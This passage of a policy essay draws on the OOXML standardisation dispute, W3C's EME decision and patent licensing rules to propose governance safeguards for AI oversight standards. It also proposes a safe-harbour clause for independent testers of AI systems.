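ISO says countries switched their votes because the revisions satisfied enough of those that had objected. That was presumably the reason in many cases, but it doesn't explain Norway's vote well. The Register's *OOXML approved as international standard?* quotes the blogger Geir Isene's account of the Norwegian meeting, where 19 of the 24 committee members opposed approval and five supported it. The standards institute's staff then decided that Norway would vote yes, and the committee protested to ISO. The European Commission questioned several national bodies, including Norway's, about alleged irregularities, according to EDRi's *OOXML adopted as a new standard by ISO*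 (2008).

A Norwegian no wouldn't have stopped OOXML either. The standard would still have had 23 of 32 votes in favour, or 15 of 22 (68%) without the upgraders. If one more established member had also switched to no, support without the upgraders would have fallen to 64%, below the threshold. The upgraders and Norway's staff could therefore have together decided a slightly closer ballot. Rules about who may join would not have dealt with Norway, but a national body can prevent that problem by requiring its staff to follow the committee's vote, or at least to publish their reasons when they don't.

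### The committee that couldn't get enough votes

The upgrades had a side effect that probably nobody intended. Eight of the eleven countries also joined SC 34, JTC 1's subcommittee on document formats, and then ignored its other work. Under JTC 1's rules, a ballot failed if more than half of the P-members didn't respond. An abstention counted as a response, so a member could meet its obligation without reading the documents.

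Updegrove's *OOXML Payback Time* (2007) reproduces the increasingly desperate weekly memos of Ken Holman, who ran SC 34's secretariat. Holman warned that the committee's work would "grind to a halt" and asked countries that cared only about OOXML to return to observer status. At the end of September, only seven of the 38 P-members had responded to one open ballot. Updegrove blamed the newcomers and wrote that two of the three most recent failed ballots would have succeeded without them.

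The committee's own records only partly support this. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34's *Summary of Voting on JTC 1/SC 34 N 870* (2007) shows that eight of 32 P-members responded to a proposal for formal ties with the XML Guild, a group of specialists. Seven of the 32 were OOXML upgraders, and none of them responded. Without them, the response would have been eight out of 25, still far too low. Of the three ballots, this was the only one that Updegrove accepted would have failed anyway.

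*Summary of Voting on JTC 1/SC 34 N 872* (2007) reports a ballot on a correction to RELAX NG, a technical standard. Of 38 countries, 14 responded, and none of the eight upgraders did. Without the upgraders, the ballot would still have failed, because 14 responses out of 30 is one short of half. It would have succeeded only if seven more countries, which Holman had welcomed as P-members in late August and early September, were also excluded, leaving 13 responses out of 23. Two of those seven, New Zealand and South Africa, had voted against OOXML.

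Updegrove made a different mistake in *Name’n and Shame’n Where the Credit is Due* (2007). The remaining three upgraders, Ecuador, Jamaica and Uruguay, did not belong to SC 34, but he assumed they had answered the later ballot and took this as a sign that the one upgrader to oppose OOXML was more conscientious.

Rick Jelliffe, a specialist in document formats who often defended the process, replied to Updegrove in the comments. He counted eleven other countries that had joined since mid-2006 and had never answered a ballot on any draft except OOXML. Because they were split about evenly over OOXML, he concluded that single-issue members on both sides had caused the trouble. Jelliffe seems to have the better explanation, though the eight upgraders clearly made things worse. Other committees besides SC 34 also had members that missed ballots. In October 2007 ISO/IEC JTC1/SC17 (2007), the committee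 for identity cards, told its secretariat to remind P-members that had missed at least ten ballots in a row.

The deadlock lasted about two months. *SC 34 Document Register* (2007) shows three ballots failing in September and early October for lack of responses, and two passing on 11 November, one of them on the XML Guild. The published resolutions of SC 34's December meeting in Kyoto list none of the eleven upgraders as attending (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 34, 2007). The members who did attend advanced a long list of projects.

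The delay did limited harm to document formats, but the same rule would be dangerous for an oversight standard, because vendors often benefit when a check on their products arrives late. If a ballot fails whenever half the members don't vote, a vendor could fill a committee with friendly members who never vote, and so delay a standard without anyone having to argue against it in public.

### What each side said about the other

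Microsoft openly encouraged its partners to join standards bodies. Tom Robertson, the company's head of standards, said these bodies were full of an "old guard" and needed new members, and compared the recruitment to a voter registration drive. After the second ballot, Microsoft pointed out that 86% of the national bodies that voted had supported OOXML. In a press release reprinted in Updegrove's *OOXML is Approved* (2008), it called this "overwhelming support" and said that experts and customers had greatly improved the text.

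Robertson had a point about the old guard, since small committees of specialists can become closed. Companies that use a format every day also have a legitimate interest in it. But places that allow voter registration drives usually close the register before election day. Voters also don't normally have to run the country's other business after the election, whereas P-members have to keep a committee going.

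Microsoft's opponents lobbied too. IBM, Google and Sun Microsystems, the company behind OpenOffice, backed ODF and had commercial reasons to want OOXML to fail. Updegrove acknowledged that Google and other ODF supporters were among the new members of national committees, though he thought they had a more genuine interest in the subject than the small software firms that voted yes. After the first ballot, *Vote closes on draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 standard*, from NZOSS, which promotes open-source software in New Zealand, urged the country to join SC 34 as a P-member so that its objections would count at the Geneva meeting. Holman welcomed New Zealand to the committee that week, but New Zealand then failed to respond to the RELAX NG ballot.

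The two campaigns weren't equal. Nothing documented on the opponents' side matches the Swedish offer or the scale of the Swedish entry. But both sides saw that joining late was an easy way to gain influence, so the rules have to work against whoever tries it next.

### Four appeals and no hearing

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval. They complained mainly about how the Geneva meeting had dealt with so many comments, although some of the four had accepted the voting form there. The heads of ISO and IEC recommended that the appeals go no further, and the decision went to the two organisations' management boards.

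The IEC board had 15 members. A motion to stop an appeal needed two thirds of the votes cast, again without abstentions. Updegrove's *Detailed IEC Voting Results on OOXML Appeals* (2008) gives the numbers:

| Appeal | For stopping it | Against stopping it | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| India | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| South Africa | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Venezuela | 9 | 3 | 3 |

Brazil's appeal came closest to going ahead. The motion to stop it won 8 of 12 votes, exactly the two thirds it needed, so it would have failed if one member had changed sides. The ballot paper added confusion by also asking whether to process the appeals, and some members gave inconsistent answers to the two questions. Australia complained that the form didn't clearly reflect what voters meant.

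The ISO board also rejected the appeals. In August 2008 the two organisations announced that they would publish OOXML because the appeals had "failed to garner sufficient support", as NISO's *ISO/IEC reject the appeals against OOXML* (2008) reported. They published the standard that November.

At least six of the 15 countries on the IEC board had voted for OOXML in March, so they had a stake in the result. Two of them, the UK and South Korea, still wanted at least some of the appeals heard. Even so, countries that voted on a decision shouldn't sit on a board that can refuse to hear appeals against it, and neither should a country that is appealing, as Brazil was. Sweden voted against hearing any of the appeals but asked for a review of the fast-track rules because the same confusion could happen again.

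ISO lost some trust because of the dispute. In September 2008, government software officials from six countries, including three of the four that had appealed, declared that they would no longer treat ISO standards as automatically valid for government use.

### Which rules would have kept the late voters out

Standards bodies and open-source projects use several kinds of rules to control who votes. The Swedish committee and the ISO upgrades are fairly hard tests of each.

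| Rule | Swedish newcomers | Eleven ISO upgrades | How a vendor's partners could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members must attend before they can vote | Stops them | Stops them if it applies to countries | Start attending earlier |
| No new voters once a proposal arrives | Stops them | Stops them | Join before the vendor submits |
| Companies with the same owner share one vote | Catches only a double vote | No effect | Partners have different owners |
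| Inactive members lose their vote | No effect | No effect on OOXML, but helps SC 34 | Reply "abstain" to every ballot |
| Each employer can hold only a few seats | No effect | No effect | Each partner is a separate employer |

**Attendance.** After the scandal, SIS began requiring members to take part before they vote. This rule would have kept the new Swedish members from voting, because they had missed the earlier discussions. A vendor that plans ahead can still get round it by asking its partners to attend a few meetings first, but twenty firms would then have to commit staff time for months, and other members would notice them. The rule also burdens honest participants. A charity with one employee may miss two meetings out of three because of travel, so remote attendance and written comments should count as taking part.

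Updegrove considered a freeze that would make new or upgraded members wait about six months before voting. This would have kept the votes of the eleven upgraded members out of the two-thirds test in September 2007. But they had all upgraded by early September, so they could have voted by early March 2008, in time for the second count. A freeze therefore has to fix the list of voters for the whole life of a proposal, including any later chance to change votes.

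The date used to determine who may vote matters just as much. Under the fast track, the submitter knows when it will submit and can get its partners to join beforehand. A better rule would allow only those who were members six months before the submission to vote. IEEE, the engineers' association, does something similar by forming a group for each draft from people who sign up to vote on it. At least 75% of that group must return a ballot and 75% must approve. Having a separate group for each draft also addresses Jelliffe's complaint, because people who care about one draft don't have to join a committee and then block its other work. The group still needs rules about who can sign up, since a vendor's partners can do so.

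Updegrove worried that a waiting period would shut out people who learn about a standard late and have a genuine interest in it. They could still speak and submit comments, which a committee has to answer, so they would lose one vote on one proposal. A commenter on his blog suggested a softer rule that would limit a committee's growth to 25% a year. Under that limit, JTC 1 could have admitted only seven of the eleven upgraders, but whoever organised first would have taken the places.

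The rule that affiliated companies share one vote was in effect the only one that SIS enforced in 2007. It caught one company voting twice but did not stop more than twenty partner firms from voting. It is still worth having for AI standards. If the committee records who employs each expert, the rule could catch cases like the seven colleagues with one line manager in Corporate Europe Observatory's interviews.

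Partner firms are harder to classify because an AI company has many of them, such as consultancies that install its models and start-ups that build on them. A committee could treat a firm as an affiliate if it gets, say, a fifth of its income from the vendor, or if the vendor paid its fee. Firms would have to declare this themselves, and some would lie or not know. Requiring this declaration would at least have made the Swedish offer a clear breach of the committee's rules, which it apparently wasn't at the time.

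**Lapse of inactive members.** ISO and IEC's general rules already had a procedure for removing inactive members' voting status, which a commenter quoted under *OOXML Payback Time*. If a P-member missed two meetings in a row or failed to vote, the secretariat reported it and the chief executive sent a reminder. A member that didn't give a satisfactory response became an observer. This process is too slow for a committee that already can't pass anything.

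A simpler rule would leave a member out of the quorum calculation once it misses a ballot. Under this rule, SC 34's RELAX NG ballot would have been valid. Only eight of the 32 members had answered the XML Guild ballot, and six more countries joined before the RELAX NG ballot closed, so the quorum would have been based on 14 members. All of the original eight responded again. But a handful of countries would then have made decisions for an international committee, and a member that missed one ballot because of a holiday would have been left out. Leaving a member out after two or three missed ballots, and counting it again as soon as it votes, seems a reasonable compromise.

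Updegrove also proposed cancelling the votes of late joiners who then stopped taking part. His critic in the comments rightly objected that companies might start using a standard and then learn that it was no longer approved.

**Caps on seats per employer** are common in open-source and internet projects. The Python programming language project allows at most two of the five members of its steering council to work for the same employer. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, allows two out of seven. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, picks ten voting members of its nominating committee at random from qualified volunteers, and no more than two can have the same main affiliation.

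Such caps work well on small bodies where one company employs many of the active contributors. They would not have helped in Sweden, where every new firm was a different employer. They should also apply only to votes, because a committee loses knowledge if it limits who can attend. ISO gave maintenance of OOXML to SC 34 rather than Ecma, and five of the 16 people at one working group meeting in June 2009 worked for Microsoft. Excluding three of them would have made it harder to fix the text.

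A cap on seats per employer also does much more to keep a council neutral between vendors than to keep it independent of them. On a seven-seat council with a limit of two seats per employer, four AI companies could hold every seat. An oversight standard needs a second limit on the combined seats of all the vendors whose systems it is used to check and the firms that get much of their income from those vendors. If a change needs a two-thirds majority, that group should hold no more than a third of the votes, which means two seats on a council of seven.

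## Settling objections and protecting independent testers

Votes decided the OOXML dispute, but W3C, the web's standards body, tries to settle technical questions by consensus. Anyone who strongly opposes a decision can ask for a review at a higher level. This gives a minority a better hearing than a ballot would, but somebody still has to decide when the objectors won't give way. In 2017, W3C's Director, Tim Berners-Lee, decided a dispute over EME, the browser interface for copy-protected video. The objectors mainly wanted legal protection for people who test other companies' products, which outside testers of AI systems also need.

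### Consensus and the Director

W3C (2018) defines consensus as a decision that a substantial number of people support and nobody formally objects to. That wording took effect a few months after the EME dispute, but Mercier (2017), in *For information*, lists no change to the definition from the 2017 rules. A formal objection is one that the objector asks the Director to consider. It should give technical arguments and propose a change that would satisfy the objector.

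One formal objection is enough to prevent consensus, but it doesn't stop the work. A decision could go through these steps:

1. The chair of a working group could record a decision despite an objection, once the group had properly considered it.
2. When the text was finished, W3C asked its Advisory Committee to review it. Each member organisation has one representative on this committee, and any of them could object again.
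3. The Director considered the objections and could approve the text, send it back or reject it.
4. A representative could appeal within three weeks. If 5% of the committee supported the appeal within a week of its announcement, all members could vote on the Director's decision.
5. The decision fell if more members voted to reject it than to approve it. The rules made this last step clear only after the EME vote.

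Under the rules, groups should also prefer a proposal that draws only weak objections to one that a large majority supports but a few people strongly oppose. This is a good principle for oversight standards because the people a check protects are often a minority on the committee. But the Director could still overrule the objectors. Singer (2015), who managed software standards at Apple, wrote that W3C was "formally a Monarchy".

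### What EME does and who wanted it

Film studios usually require streaming companies to encrypt their films and control how people play them, which is known as digital rights management (DRM). Viewers used to have to install a separate program in the browser, called a plug-in. EME replaces the plug-in with a standard interface. The web page checks which decryption systems the browser has and selects one. That system produces a request for a key, which the page sends to the streaming company's server. The browser then passes the server's reply to a decryption module, which unlocks the video. The module is closed software that the standard doesn't define.

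Netflix wanted EME so it could stop relying on plug-ins, and it expected better performance, battery life and security. The studios wanted to deliver films reliably without giving up copy protection. Browser makers, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, could offer these films without the security problems of plug-ins, and people could keep watching in a browser instead of switching to an app. Many of these companies praised the standard in statements that W3C (2017) published with its announcement.

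### Why testers were at risk

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works, and many other countries have similar laws. Companies can sue under these laws even when someone bypassed a lock for a lawful reason, such as looking for a security flaw, and some have argued that publishing the flaw is also illegal. Berners-Lee himself wrote that section 1201 put innocent security researchers at risk of "dire punishment".

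The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, collected evidence that the law deterred research. For example, Jay Radcliffe, a security consultant with diabetes, didn't test several insulin pumps because a lawyer advised against it. EFF reported that Radcliffe considered the pumps too unsafe to use and injected insulin by hand.

EFF's examples concerned medical devices, cars and voting machines, not video in browsers. In February 2017 Berners-Lee was still asking for examples of researchers who had run into this sort of problem. But researchers who drop their work on a lawyer's advice never get sued, so a shortage of court cases doesn't show that the law is harmless.

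### The covenant clause by clause

EFF opposed DRM altogether, but proposed as a compromise that W3C could standardise EME if the companies involved promised not to use anti-circumvention law against testers and some others. EFF modelled this covenant on W3C's patent policy.

| Part of the covenant | What it said | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | It applied to everyone in a working group whose specification provided, required or recommended DRM | It bound members, staff and invited experts, but no company outside the group |
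| Promise | Participants would never bring or join a lawsuit under section 1203 of the DMCA, which lets companies sue over section 1201, or under similar laws elsewhere | A company couldn't change its mind later or join someone else's case |
| Act (a) | Getting round any implementation of the specification | Protected people who bypass the lock to test it |
| Act (b) | Publishing an implementation that doesn't comply with the specification | Protected developers of alternative players |
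| Act (c) | Disclosing a flaw in the specification or in any implementation | Protected researchers who publish what they find |
| Exception | Other parts of copyright law still applied | Companies could still sue people for copying films illegally |

The text was broader than EFF's usual summary of it. Cory Doctorow, who represented EFF at W3C, wrote that companies could still use the DMCA in cases of copyright infringement. But act (a) covered anyone who broke the lock, whatever their purpose, so a company would have had to rely on other claims even against someone who broke it to pirate films. EFF answered that it had surveyed the American cases and that every one could have gone ahead on other grounds. That may be right, but a studio would understandably still not want to give up the DMCA claim. W3C says its members voted on a different version from the one EFF published, so the published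 text may not be exactly what they rejected.

Critics also pointed out that the covenant wouldn't bind companies outside W3C, including most entertainment companies. EFF replied that partial protection would still be useful. It also argued that a company that makes a DRM system can sue more easily than a film company, which has to show that someone broke into one of its films. And if members were certain that the DMCA didn't apply to EME, they would lose nothing by promising not to use that law.

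### How W3C handled it

EFF had joined W3C in 2013 to challenge its work on DRM, according to InfoQ. EFF proposed the covenant as part of a formal objection when the EME working group needed more time. A W3C task force spent several months on the idea, and members exchanged hundreds of emails. W3C says a large majority didn't want EFF's covenant or a slightly different one from another member. In April 2016, W3C let the work on EME continue.

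Doctorow then asked the working group to discuss the covenant before finishing the standard. Its chair, Paul Cotton of Microsoft, answered that this was outside the group's charter, which sets out what it may work on. W3C defended Cotton's reading and said that a chair has no veto. That was probably correct under the rules, but it left no forum for settling the covenant, because the working group couldn't discuss it and the wider membership had stopped looking for agreement.

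A later extension of the charter also drew about 23 objections, according to Le Hégaret (2017), who managed the project for W3C. When members reviewed the finished text that spring, its opponents included the German National Library, Britain's Royal National Institute of Blind People and Brave, a new browser company.

In June 2017 Joseph Lorenzo Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group, suggested a much narrower covenant. An email from Doctorow (2017) shows that it would have covered only researchers who examine products for privacy and security flaws. Watson (2017), who represented Netflix, replied that it resembled an earlier proposal by Yandex, the Russian technology company. EFF says Netflix dismissed the idea out of hand and that W3C's chief executive then effectively killed it. If EFF's account is accurate, Netflix's refusal suggests that it was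 not only concerned about pirates and makers of unauthorised players, because the narrow version would have left companies free to sue both.

Berners-Lee approved EME on 6 July. W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017) answers seven groups of objections. Some of them had led the editors to improve the text, for instance by gathering the privacy and security requirements for decryption modules into one place and clarifying how captions should work. But Berners-Lee overruled the objection about the covenant.

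### The case for publishing and the case for waiting

In W3C's *On EME in HTML5*, Berners-Lee argued mainly that W3C couldn't prevent DRM. If it refused to publish EME, browser makers would build the same thing elsewhere, or studios would move their films to apps and set-top boxes. He thought that move would be worse for viewers. An app can record exactly which parts of a film someone watches, while a browser can run the decryption module in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the module can access or damage. Keeping films on the web also lets people link to them and discuss them.

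W3C said it had tried several times to reach agreement on the covenant and failed. Members had strongly supported starting the work, with no mention of a covenant, and the group had produced what they asked for. Berners-Lee didn't think a minority should be able to block the result at the end. W3C did recommend that companies not use the DMCA against security and privacy researchers, and it invited them to adopt voluntary guidelines. It considered changing the law a matter for public policy, outside the scope of a technical body.

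EFF replied that W3C's own reasons for publishing EME depended on the covenant. A sandbox protects privacy only if it works, so outsiders have to be able to attack it and publish what they find. EFF (2017) made a similar point about accessibility. EME leaves room for warnings about flashing images that can cause epileptic seizures. No group of volunteers could watch all of Netflix to write those warnings. Software could find the flashes, but it would have to get round the DRM first. New browser companies would also struggle, because they need to license a decryption module and accept its restrictions.

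EFF seems to have the better argument about the sandbox. Berners-Lee admitted that the specification doesn't define how far a browser must restrict the module, so viewers depend on each browser maker's choices. The sandbox's privacy benefit is also worth much less if researchers can't safely check it.

Berners-Lee was probably right that W3C had little leverage by then, since nearly every browser already supported EME in 2016. EFF thought W3C had more leverage than it realised, because the companies needed its patent policy for a shared DRM interface. The companies spent years on the standard, which suggests that they valued W3C's approval, though not necessarily enough to accept the covenant.

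W3C also treated the two proposals differently. It dropped the covenant because members couldn't reach consensus on it, then published EME without consensus. W3C can defend this, because the group had a charter to write EME and nobody had agreed to a new legal obligation. But it means that the side that got its terms into the charter could succeed without winning consensus.

### The appeal vote

EFF appealed, then withdrew the appeal for procedural reasons. Doctorow (2017) filed it again on 21 July. More than 5% of members supported it, according to Mercier (2017), so W3C held a vote. In its resignation letter, quoted in Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved*, EFF called this the first appeal against the Director in W3C's history.

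EFF had wanted members to vote on whether to negotiate a covenant before publishing EME. It said that nobody had ever asked them this, which is hard to reconcile with W3C's account of the 2016 discussions. The records are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how formal that earlier vote was. Members could only say on the ballot whether they approved of the Director's decision, so a member that wanted both EME and a covenant had no way to express that.

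The vote ended in mid-September with 108 members for the decision, 57 against and 20 abstaining. The majority was 58.4% if abstentions are counted and 65.5% if they are not.

| Counted against | Calculation | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| All ballots | 108 of 185 | 58.4% |
| Votes for or against | 108 of 165 | 65.5% |
| All W3C members | 108 of more than 400 | Under 27% |

InfoQ reports that 58.4% of members voted to proceed, but this is the share of ballots, and more than half of the members didn't vote. It measures how many participants were willing to back the decision, with abstentions counted as a lack of support. Among those who took a side, 65.5% voted to proceed, or nearly two to one, which is the fairer measure of who won.

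Neither figure amounts to consensus. Under W3C's definition, even 99% support isn't consensus if the remaining 1% formally objects, and more than a third of the votes for or against EME went to the objectors. EME would also have narrowly failed the two-thirds test that OOXML had to pass at ISO and IEC, which would have required 110 of the 165 votes. W3C's threshold was lower because its members were voting on whether to overturn a decision that the Director had already made.

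W3C didn't publish how each member voted. It argues that confidentiality lets companies speak frankly. EFF says W3C's leaders had reprimanded it for revealing even the rough result of an earlier vote. This secrecy makes it hard to judge whether vendors had captured the standard. They kept out a protection that testers wanted, but each company had only one vote, and nobody outside W3C can tell how many of the 108 had a commercial interest in EME. Anyone could look up how each country voted on OOXML. An oversight standards body should publish its members' votes too, at least on objections about testing.

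W3C published EME on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned. Jeff Jaffe, W3C's chief executive, argued in *Reflections on the EME debate* that the process had worked. He said the debate had been respectful, everyone had been able to speak, and critics had improved the standard's security, privacy and accessibility. Even if all of this is true, the researchers still didn't get the protection they needed.

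### The council that replaced the Director

W3C now has a council, instead of one person, decide formal objections that its staff can't resolve. Under the rules published by W3C (2023), anyone can file an objection, including people who don't belong to a member organisation. Staff first try to find a compromise. If they can't within 90 days, they start forming the council from two mostly elected groups, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group. The council should decide unanimously, but can decide by simple majority. If two members work for the same organisation and vote the same way, their votes count as one.

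The council must publish its reasons and any minority opinion. It names the people who took part but doesn't disclose how they voted. A conflict of interest doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. The potential council members vote on whether to exclude a colleague, so an employee of a company with a stake in the result could judge the objection.

W3C changed the rules again in August 2025. PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates* (2025) reports that Berners-Lee no longer takes part in the councils, and that appeals now need a larger majority when turnout is low. A simple majority is still enough if at least 20% of members vote, as they did over EME.

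By July 2026, W3C listed ten formal cases. Councils had overruled objections in five and upheld one, which concerned a plan to mark as obsolete an interface for making phones vibrate. In three others, the potential council members adopted the staff's recommendation, and they passed the last case to W3C's chief executive. Ten cases are too few to show a bias against objectors, especially as staff may settle the easier disputes before a council forms.

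A council might have been more sympathetic to the covenant than Berners-Lee was. In 2015 the Technical Architecture Group, whose members would have held many of the seats, said W3C policy should ensure that broad testing and audit remained possible. But a council can't impose a solution. W3C expects the people responsible for a proposal to find a way forward themselves, according to its guide to the process. Upholding the objection would have sent EME back to a working group that included the companies opposed to the covenant.

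EME's supporters would then have had a reason to bargain, since they couldn't publish until they had dealt with the objection. But members can appeal a council's decision. If members had voted on an appeal as they did in 2017, the 108 would have outvoted the 57 and published EME without the covenant. The council gives objectors a better hearing, but it probably wouldn't have changed the result.

Another 2025 change may help objectors more. W3C (2025) introduced a "charter refinement" phase, during which people can raise problems before members vote on starting the work. PPC Land reports that the phase lasts between 28 days and six months, and that W3C must respond to every issue filed. Someone who wanted a covenant could now ask for it before the companies had built anything.

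### Testing AI models from outside

People who test AI models face more kinds of legal threats than EFF's covenant addressed. A developer's terms of service may ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that these bans, read broadly, can cover ordinary testing. For example, a researcher who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous medical advice may have to send it thousands of automated questions.

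Independent testers also have to worry about computer-misuse laws. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and lets companies sue people who do. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren* (2021), so breaking a website's terms is less likely to count as a crime, but testers who get past a technical barrier still run a legal risk. A developer can also stop the research without going to court, by closing the researcher's account.

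In 2025 Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors proposed protections for researchers who have no contract with the developer. They want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against a researcher unless evidence shows the researcher broke the company's rules for testing. They supply legal language that developers can adopt, and suggest paying people who report flaws. Companies that already pay for reports often do so only for security flaws, and many developers provide only an email address for reports. The proposal would extend these payments to flaws in safety and trustworthiness, and let researchers report anonymously.

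The proposal also includes a standard flaw report, similar to the one Mueller and Yoo wanted. Researchers would also list the policies the flaw violates. If the flaw is in a model's answers, they should state how often the flawed answers appear for relevant prompts, because a model may give a bad answer once in a thousand tries. A new coordination centre would pass each report to the affected companies, because the same flaw often works on several models and a researcher who tells only one developer may leave the others exposed.

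These ideas would make testing much easier, but a developer that writes its own safe harbour decides what counts as acceptable testing and can usually change its mind later. Even a generous policy isn't much use if the developer can withdraw it after the test. Anyone relying on a developer's policy should check whether it covers bias and safety as well as security, whether it protects the researcher's account, and whether the researcher can publish findings the developer disputes.

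### A clause that members accept when they join

A standards body could avoid these problems by writing one promise for all its members. EFF's covenant is a good starting point because it is irrevocable and protects outsiders. For AI, it would have to cover more kinds of retaliation and say more about how testers should behave. The clause could read roughly as follows:

1. Each member makes this promise for itself and every company it controls. It protects anyone who tests in good faith, including people who don't belong to this body.
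2. The promise covers testing any AI system within the scope of this body's standards, getting round a safeguard where the test requires it, keeping evidence, and reporting or publishing the results.
3. The member will not sue, threaten to sue or file a criminal complaint over these acts, whether under computer-misuse law, anti-circumvention law or its own terms of service.
4. The member will not close a tester's account, cut off access or put pressure on the tester's employer because of these acts.
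5. Testers must follow this body's rules of conduct. They may not damage a service, collect more personal data than they need or demand money for their silence, and they must give the developer a fixed time to respond before publishing.
6. The member keeps its claims against anyone who breaks these rules, and its ordinary claims for copyright infringement.
7. A member that accuses a tester of breaking the rules must prove it to a panel with no AI vendors on it. It may act first only to stop serious harm that is already happening.
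8. The promise covers every test that begins while the company is a member, and the company can't withdraw it by leaving.

Items 5 and 6 deal with most of the objection that criminals will claim to be testers, because they deny protection to anyone who steals customer data or blackmails a company. They also address the complaint that EFF's text would have protected pirates. The panel will still get some cases wrong, and a developer waiting for a ruling may lose time. The exception for serious harm reduces that risk. Developers will be tempted to use it too often, so the panel should review each use afterwards.

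Publication is harder to settle. Software security researchers often give companies about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, but an AI developer may need longer if it has to retrain a model, and a technique that defeats one model's safeguards may work on several others. The panel could extend the deadline once if the developer shows that it is working on a fix. Some details should stay private for longer. For example, a researcher who gets a model to explain how to make a dangerous virus should be able to publish that fact without publishing the instructions.

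The clause also can't stop a company that never joins from suing, or a prosecutor from bringing a case even if no member complains. Regulators and large customers could give companies a reason to join by preferring standards from bodies with such a clause.

### Why the clause has to come first

A company is most likely to accept an obligation when it still wants something in return. Before W3C chartered the EME work, the companies needed its members' agreement to begin. By the time EFF's covenant reached members, the working group already existed, and browsers widely adopted EME before the text was final. Berners-Lee could then say, with some justification, that the objectors wanted to change the terms after the work was done.

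A new AI standards body should therefore put the clause in its membership agreement, or at least in each group's charter before drafting begins. Companies then know the terms before they invest, and those that won't accept them can stay out. The body could lose some useful members this way, but it is better to learn that a developer won't tolerate outside testing before that developer has written much of the standard.

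An existing body has less leverage, but it can add the clause when a group's charter comes up for renewal or when work starts on a new version. EFF suggested using the charter renewal for EME, since members who disliked the new charter could leave the group. Members will be more willing to agree if the next version contains something they want.

This approach suits a consortium, where companies sign the membership agreement themselves. It is less suited to ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC, because their members are national bodies, and a promise not to sue from Sweden's standards institute wouldn't bind an AI company. Those organisations would have to require the promise from each company that sends an expert, and they would first need to record who employs the experts.

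## Securing patent rights

Anyone may read a published standard, but that doesn't give them permission to use the inventions it describes. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from the filing date. Someone who independently comes up with the same invention can still infringe the patent. A company that owns a patent on something a standard requires can therefore control who uses the standard, even if it wins no votes in the standards body.

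Suppose an AI logging standard requires a particular method of sealing entries so that nobody can change them unnoticed, and an AI vendor owns the patent on that method. The vendor could charge every rival that keeps such logs. It could also refuse a licence to an independent auditor whose software has to check the seals. Standards bodies and companies use several kinds of promise to prevent this. The promises differ mainly in whom they bind and whether the patent owner can still charge for a licence.

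### What makes a claim essential

A patent ends with a list of claims, which define what others may not do without the owner's permission. Patent owners' promises about a standard normally cover only essential claims, those that nobody can implement the standard without infringing. Under W3C's patent policy, a claim is essential if there was no way to meet the standard's requirements without infringing it when W3C first published the relevant text for patent review, so an owner can't escape its promise by pointing to an alternative invented later.

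The definition leaves out examples, technologies that the standard merely refers to, and general tools such as compilers, so the standard's wording affects which patent claims the vendor's promise covers. If the logging standard required companies only to seal their entries, and gave the vendor's method as an example, developers could choose another method. The vendor's claim would no longer be essential, so the promise wouldn't cover it. But if the reference implementation used the vendor's method, many developers would copy that implementation and could then owe the vendor money.

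### Reasonable terms at ISO and IEC

ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, share a patent policy, which ITU publishes. CEN and CENELEC have endorsed it too, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Guidelines for Implementation of the Common Policy on Patents*, so it also applies to the European AI standards. Participants should report any relevant patents they know of. The owner of a reported patent then chooses one of three options on a form:

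1. It will license the patent to everyone free of charge, on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
2. It will license the patent to everyone on reasonable and non-discriminatory (RAND) terms, which can include a fee.
3. It refuses both, and the standard must then not contain anything that depends on the patent.

These organisations don't decide what a reasonable fee is. Guidelines from ITU (2018) leave negotiations to the companies and forbid committees to take a position on whether a patent is valid or essential. National bodies can therefore approve a standard before anyone knows what it will cost to use. A fee that a large company barely notices could make free software impossible. If a patent owner wanted €1 per installation, a charity that gave its audit tool to 100,000 people would owe €100,000 and have no sales revenue to pay it with.

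Even under the free option, the patent owner can require a signed agreement with other reasonable conditions, including limits on the field of use. An auditor might then need a contract with the vendor it wants to check, and would have to reveal its plans to get one.

The option to refuse a license protects users from a standard they can't legally implement, but it also lets a vendor remove a check it dislikes if it holds a patent the check relies on. A refusal after approval also triggers a review of the standard. A committee can reduce the risk of abuse by allowing several ways to meet each requirement, so that no single patent blocks it.

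The policy has some strengths. An owner can replace its declaration only with one that is better for users. ITU's form also treats declarations under the first two options as binding on anyone who later buys the patent, with the caveat that this may not hold under some countries' laws. But participants don't have to search for patents, so an essential one can turn up years later. ITU (2022) is a newer edition of the guidelines, which committees should check for changes.

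### Free licences at W3C

W3C also considered allowing RAND terms. It removed them from its draft policy after open-source developers and many of its own members objected, according to InternetNews' *W3C Removes RAND From Patent Policy*.

Its current policy requires all working group participants to license their essential claims free of charge to anyone in the world for the life of the patents. A patent owner can require the same in return, and can suspend the licence of a user who sues it over essential claims. The owner can add routine terms, such as which country's law applies, but can't otherwise restrict what users do. A vendor therefore couldn't make an auditor accept limits on testing as a condition of the licence.

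To exclude a patent from licensing, a participant must name the patent and the part of the text it covers within 150 days of the first public draft. If a later draft for patent review adds new material, participants have 60 days to exclude patents on that material only. A company that leaves the group within 90 days of the first public draft has no licensing obligation for that standard. If it leaves later, it must still license its patent claims that cover the drafts published before it left, except any it properly excluded.

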